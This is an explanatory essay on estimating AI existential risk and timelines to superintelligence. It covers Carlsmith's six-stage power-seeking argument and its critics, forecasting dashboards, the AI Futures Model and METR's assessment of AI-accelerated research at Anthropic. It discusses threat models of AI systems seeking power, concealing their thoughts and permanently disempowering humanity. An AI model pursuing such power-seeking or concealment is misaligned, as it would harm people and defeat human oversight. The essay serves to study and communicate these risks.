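Breaking an estimate into parts makes it easier to examine. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021 while he was working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

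Carlsmith divides the route to catastrophe into six stages, like one path through an engineer's event tree. He gives each stage a probability that assumes all the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
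| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. It is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each stage, because those changes multiply too. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five stages and making the last one certain gives 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or about 13%. That is about two and a half times the original result, yet few people could defend the difference between 40% and 50% at any one stage. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

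Separate stages show where people disagree. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responded in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* to a shorter version with three stages, for which Carlsmith also got about 5%. Soares gave the stages 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. They differ little on the first stage, whether anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. If Carlsmith's 65% applies there too, he gives the other two stages a combined chance of about 8%, while Soares gives them 90%. They disagree mainly about whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether unsafe ones would overpower humanity.

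Soares also objects that the method produces estimates that are too low, an error he calls the multi-stage fallacy. Part of the error is failing to adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two safeguards fails 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives a 25% chance that both fail. But if the first safeguard fails, control is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance of failing too. The correct chance that both fail is therefore 41%. The reactor analysts made a similar mistake when they underestimated common causes of pump failure.

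A long list of stages also tends to produce a low estimate if the forecaster is reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. Six stages at 80% each multiply to only 26%. And a single list leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Soares mentions that somebody might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive to deploy.

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct, because his percentages are explicitly conditional on the earlier stages, and an event that requires six things to happen is less likely than any one of them. The objection to multiplying stages is that people are bad at imagining a world in which four alarming things have already happened and then estimating the probability of a fifth. A forecaster can check for this problem by also estimating the final outcome directly and asking why the two answers differ.

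Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks the usual calculation misleads in the opposite direction, because it hides how uncertain each input is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 5%, the same as Carlsmith's total, though the forecaster thinks the risk is probably tiny. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3%. The average is still the right figure for someone who has to choose a precaution today, since the bad case might be true. The spread matters more to someone who can wait and find out which case is true.

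### Stating ignorance separately

A single percentage can't show how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. Based on the sides seen, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls the one in six the "belief" in a star, the four in six its "plausibility", and the gap between them ignorance.

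For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two. An expert who assigns 25% to catastrophe, 75% to safety and nothing to ignorance ends up with an estimate of 25%. So does one who assigns 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. The first expert claims to understand the problem well and the second claims to know almost nothing about it, but a politician who hears "25%" from both can't tell the difference.

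The method's results can vary widely depending on how analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If an analyst treats the rest of each expert's 100% as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the analyst treats it as confidence that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives about 4%. Lohn calls the variation between combination methods an important shortcoming, and admits that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The most useful part of the proposal needs no new mathematics. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against one is.

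### What a usable number carries

A published probability needs a definition of the outcome, a time horizon, any conditions, the basis for the estimate, and some idea of what would change it. Leaving out even one can mislead people. Wright placed Hubinger's September figure, more than 10%, next to an earlier one of about 80%. The September figure was for the death of all humans within ten years, while the earlier one was for "existential risk", a term that can include a permanent loss of human control that people survive. Wright also quoted the earlier figure without a deadline. The two figures therefore don't show that Hubinger had become much less worried.

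A forecast's time horizon and conditions are easily lost when it is restated. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restated it as "by 2030", which cut ten years to about four. Christiano's lecture included a second figure, roughly a coin flip for an AI takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Wilkins's article opened by saying that a coin toss might be the best odds available "over the next year or so", which dropped the condition and attached the one-year horizon of the 20% estimate to the coin flip.

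In the October 2026 essay *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers publicly explains the basis for his view. He defines the outcome as extinction caused by AI and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He describes the debate as layers of argument, starting with the objections that first come to mind, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies. In January 2025 his main objection was that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people. He now thinks he was relying on first-layer arguments, and he tells readers who dismiss the risk on similar grounds that they need answers to the standard replies.

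Gowers does use one number, writing that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't require a p(doom), since it depends only on the size of the reduction. Eight million is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%, but reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. The calculation also assumes that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, and whether they can is about as hard to estimate as the risk.

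In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) explains why he puts a 50% chance on everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI. He says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether this happens. He says he is "not claiming precision". He chose a number near 50% because several basic disagreements about AI remain unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course. He says an AI would need to be good at hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning in coordination with other AIs, and that companies already train for similar abilities.

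Readers can therefore see what Irving means by the outcome and why he is worried. It is less clear whether his 50% allows for the chance that nobody builds such systems. In his case the difference may be small, because he told Tom Reed in an August 2026 interview that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. The difference matters more to readers who think a pause is likely. His argument from unresolved disagreement is a good reason to reject 1% and 99%, but it supports 20% or 70% nearly as well as 50%. Irving wants a pause now, and with the invented costs above, a pause would be worthwhile at 20%, 50% or 70%.

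A forecaster could make a complete statement in a few sentences, for example: "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 if governments add no major new controls. This is my own judgement, based mainly on how poorly we can check what these systems are doing, and I could defend anything from 3% to 30%. I would halve my estimate if independent testers could reliably detect deception." Critics could then dispute any part of it. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, not to stop publishing.

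### Forecasting smaller losses as well

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction after it comes true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute has begun to forecast smaller disasters as well as the largest ones. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is a public dashboard that shows AI models' estimates of the chances of various catastrophes. The institute announced the dashboard in September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

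At launch the institute used four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each one searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute publishes the median. It repeats the process every week. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. On September 10, 2026, the median chance of one caused by AI was:

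| Horizon | Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% |

The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. When each model assumed that AI would advance faster over the next six months than that model had forecast, the estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. Harford's column gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%. Because the dashboard changes weekly, anyone quoting it should include the date.

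AIRO also covers cumulative harm from AI incidents, starting at levels far below a global catastrophe. Harford puts the lowest at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. A higher one is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. People can observe losses of this size and compare them with the forecasts. If AI caused thousand-death accidents much more often than the models predicted, that would be a reason to distrust the models' lower estimates for larger disasters too.

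The comparison may not extend to the systems people fear, which don't exist yet. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from AI so far would describe current technology. The models' general skill is better established. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers still have to find out how quickly that accuracy declines on less ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the forecaster who never goes below 1% applies to AI models as much as to people. The four models have also probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so they may share blind spots.

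## Estimating when superintelligence will arrive, and why it is hard

The AI models behind the AIRO dashboard gave a higher chance of catastrophe by 2030 under assumptions of faster progress, so an estimate of risk depends partly on an estimate of timing. Forecasters of timing at least have trends to measure. They choose a milestone, find a trend that leads toward it, decide what level would count as arrival, and extend the trend to that level. Then they adjust the date for whatever the calculation leaves out.

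The research group Epoch AI describes the usual forecasting method as drawing a line on a graph and extending it "as far as you dare". In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), it grants that this works well enough to be the state of the art, but objects that forecasters extend whatever is easy to measure when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself.

### Milestones and trends in the AI Futures Model

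AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a simulation that anyone can rerun online with their own inputs. Its builders forecast a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the company's human researchers too |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
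| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The milestones follow the order in which the builders expect AI to progress. AI first takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. It then becomes as good as the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the builders call research taste. After that, AI improves AI without human help. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, could therefore arrive years before superintelligence. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the builders, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

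The project first used METR's time horizon to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR gives AI models software and research tasks that human experts have already completed while being timed. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. Forecasters who require higher reliability use the 80% time horizon, which is shorter.

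METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, put the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. Both figures depend on how well METR can time people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, pointed out that METR's longer tasks tended to be done by more skilled experts, which distorts the scale. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and time. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

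By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had added two more trends. The first is the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines dozens of benchmarks. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. They prefer the second trend, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They have a better idea of what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder than what level of revenue or what time horizon would.

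Nobody has measured coding uplift well. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average estimate was about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what the figure meant. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the survey framed its questions. METR's second trial found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because programmers dropped out. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2x.

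### Four months or six

A simple version of the calculation needs only three inputs. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20x for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the doubling time applies to the excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

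Small changes to the inputs move the date a good deal. The full simulation puts the Automated Coder at 32x in its median case, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues think is a little high. With both thresholds and three doubling times, the same formula gives:

| Doubling time | Arrival if 20x is enough | Arrival if it takes 32x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2028 | April 2028 |
| 5 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |
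| 6 months | October 2028 | February 2029 |

If an AI's time horizon doubles every six months instead of every four, arrival is delayed by nine or ten months. The delay is longer when the threshold is further away. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 16 hours and the forecaster requires a working year, or 2,000 hours. That takes seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 42 at the slower one, a delay of 14 months.

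The starting value matters even more here because its measurements vary so widely. With a five-month doubling time and a 20x threshold, starting from the Anthropic staff's 4x brings the Automated Coder's estimated arrival forward to September 2027. Starting from 1.04x, the bottom of METR's range, delays it to spring 2030.

### From the model to a personal forecast

The full simulation runs many times with different inputs and produces a spread of dates, which each forecaster then adjusts by judgement. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

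| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output and moved it one month earlier. Halstead thought the forecast was too confident and cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland added time for a possible shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes. He had also added time to the forecast from the group's earlier model, giving a median of 2030 for a similar milestone when the model gave December 2028. He thought his instinct had been more reliable than that model. No formula produces these adjustments, but they can be large. In December 2025 they moved Lifland's median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

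The three men used the same model, but their median forecasts differed by more than two years. They disagreed far more about how late arrival might be. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance of arrival after October 2070.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that his estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all produced nearly the same date. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when one person guesses the inputs for all three estimates. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

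### What counts as arrival

People who discuss "timelines" often have different events in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six: an AI with particular abilities, a visible effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the end of human involvement in AI research, an overt AI takeover, and everyone's death. Years could separate the first from the last. Even for similar events, wording can change the forecast. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation.

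Even forecasters who agree on the milestone may not know where it lies on the trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether an Automated Coder needed an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which changes the forecast arrival date by about three and a half years if each doubling takes four months. He later cut his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the same doubling time, that change brings the forecast arrival forward by more than six months.

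### Curves that may bend

Steady doubling gives a straight line on the graphs forecasters use, but the true trend may curve. The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially because it thinks AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. In December 2025, replacing this curve with steady doubling delayed Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling at the faster rate of recent models gave 2030.

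The blogger titotal challenged such a curve in June 2025, in a long critique of the timing model behind *AI 2027*. One version of that model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to ten times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts and whatever threshold the forecaster sets. Much of the result that readers might credit to the data therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve. titotal found too little evidence for that shape, and also criticised how the model handled the speed-up from AI before full automation.

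Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the use of such models and the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described errors it had found in its old model. The model had assumed that software research doesn't get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put full coding automation in December 2031, five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from a smaller estimated effect of AI assistance. The rest came in roughly equal parts from revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

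The project kept its faster-than-exponential curve, so it never conceded titotal's main point. The old model did have less support than its detail suggested, as titotal argued. But a flawed model can still give the right date, and by November 2026 the same forecasters again expected dramatic automation of AI research in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It fitted several curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

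It is harder to tell whether this is a lasting trend or a single jump. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. He expected a slowdown because they could not keep expanding it so quickly once it used most of their training budget. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised a similar doubt about industry revenue, which seemed to be accelerating because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Once Anthropic had caught up, its growth might fall to the industry's average.

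### AI that speeds up AI research

AI doing AI research could accelerate progress more than anything else. But speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power. A programmer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it. A note from METR (2026) includes a guess that overall progress would double only when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive.

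Better AI has better research taste and gets more from each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. To compare these effects, the AI Futures Project considers a case in which AI does all the research and improves only in taste, with no extra computing power. In its December 2025 median case, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of its simulations, and no more than about 70% as long in 17%.

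Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings take about 19 months if each later one takes 70% as long as the last, but 13 years if each takes 20% longer than the last. Nobody has observed an AI that does research without people, so forecasters have to infer which case is closer to the truth from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other tasks. Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model much on the date of the Automated Coder and trusted it even less on this question.

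### Limits on computing power and deliberate slowdown

Companies have improved AI partly by using more chips each year. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress, not counting any help from AI. By August, Halstead expected spending on computing to be higher than in the model's figures from the previous December.

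Computing limits also apply after AI takes over research. A better training method helps only once a company has used it to train a new model, which takes time and chips. When Lifland and colleagues added this step to their simulation, very fast progress after the Automated Coder became less likely. AI could loosen the limit by designing chips and automating factories. The simulation leaves this out, so Lifland raises his own estimate of the chance that superintelligence follows quickly.

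Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose. Until August 2026 the forecasters hadn't agreed whether their dates allowed for this. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

An overall forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2028 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of an agreement that would certainly delay it past that date. The overall chance of reaching it by then is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%. The median is now later than 2028, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

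### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Much of the best evidence about AI-assisted research is inside the companies. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that private information had pushed him toward shorter timelines, but readers could neither check nor use that information. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff internal data and let them interview its researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026.

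Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. This was a judgement that drew on interviews and internal records as well as benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of the benchmark analysis, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

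| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. But scores from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

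METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is six times METR's estimate of the speed-up in the company's progress.

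Outsiders can't check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has an interest in how fast its progress looks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR took no payment for the work, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

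Anthropic's public wording also shows how much outsiders can miss. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report, and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

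The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

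Some qualifications disappeared within days. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its opening summary omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the range from 1.3x to 3x a confidence interval, though METR had offered it informally as the range of values that wouldn't surprise them.

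### How the estimate changed forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up at least that large in November 2026. They now all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

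Keeping only the simulations that matched an estimated 1.7x speed-up gave a new median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most of the simulations that matched 1.7x. Extending recent trends without the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Many of these extrapolations start from Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so if that evidence is misleading, several will be wrong together.

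A result that had less than a 4% chance under a model is a good reason to doubt the model, but also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially one with as wide a range as METR's. If Anthropic's true overall speed-up was 1.3x and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.2x, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

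Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was speeding up. His argument is fair if the companies' statements were credible, but outsiders had little way of knowing whether they were, which is why METR's visit was valuable.

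### Where the forecasts stand

At the end of 2026, prominent forecasts range from next year to several decades away, but they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
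| Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
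| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Transformation of the economy by AI | Decades |

Legg's figure, which Digg reported in November, is a provisional update of a long-held view. According to the AI Futures Project, he has said since 2001 that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but the two may differ only in their definitions. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which very few humans could do. Both men could be right if AI reaches ordinary human ability in 2027 and Einstein's in 2029.

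Lifland and colleagues disagree with Hassabis about facts. They think AI that equals top experts at virtually everything could well arrive a year or two before his date for AI with the normal human range of abilities. Their milestone is at least as hard to reach as his, so different definitions can't fully explain the disagreement. They also disagree with Mowshowitz about facts, since he uses their milestone and their year, but that disagreement is small.

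FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original *AI 2027* timing forecast, also disagreed with the other forecasters on the facts. It predicted a wait for superhuman coders about three times as long as the others did. It made this forecast before the evidence of 2026, but the disagreement is unlikely to be a misunderstanding, because the forecasts were for the same milestone and the difference was so large.

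The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about definitions. They describe AI as a "normal technology" and expect its economic effects to take decades, because hospitals, courts and businesses change slowly. An AI company could automate its own research in 2027 while most offices carried on much as before. The two sides also disagree about what would happen next. Lifland and colleagues think self-improving AI could soon become powerful enough to change the world even if organisations were slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and the need for real-world testing would still limit its effects.

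A newspaper could report both Legg's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues as "human-level AI by 2027", but the two forecasts are about different events. At the end of 2027, Anthropic's models might be able to do the thinking of an ordinary office worker while the company still needed human researchers to choose its experiments. In that case, the event Legg considers likely would have happened, but not the one Lifland and colleagues consider likely.

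## Asking experts, and reporting what they said

Legg, Hassabis, and Lifland and his colleagues each chose their own milestone, which makes their dates hard to compare. In a survey, everyone gets the same question, but the result still depends on whom the organisers invite, who replies, how the organisers define the milestone, and whether they request a year or a probability. Rewording the question can shift the experts' estimated date for human-level AI by decades.

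AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran its best-known survey in October 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, which let the team cover more subjects and try several wordings. To forecast a milestone, a respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047. In 2022, answers to the same question had put it at 2060.

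### Who gets the invitation and who answers it

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. That group was the most likely to reply, and Walsh thought its members might be predisposed to expect high-level machine intelligence early.

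AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could reach, offering payment, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Even so, about 85% of those invited didn't take part. If the people who didn't take part were much less worried about AI than those who did, the survey would overstate researchers' concern.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that any such bias is small. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little thought gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, the same as the whole group. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, but they expected human-level AI sooner and saw more risk, so their lower response rate biases the results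 the other way, toward later dates and lower risk.

This is good evidence that the 5% didn't come from a few worried enthusiasts. It can't rule out a subtler bias, because nobody knows what the other 17,000 people would have said. Other surveys have the same problem, often worse. Grace cites a 2025 survey of similar size with a 4% response rate.

Some critics object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace answered that it was important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. The survey shows that many do. But the lack of a specified cause limits what else we can learn from the answers,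 since a respondent who fears engineered viruses and one who fears an uncontrollable AI may both write 5%.

### Every task or every occupation

Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' first survey, used a stricter definition, under which machines must do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The survey's 50% date was 2061. Because it asked about a harder milestone, comparing the two surveys does not show that experts had become more sceptical.

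In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations. The second group forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them for that work. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected humanity to have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations".

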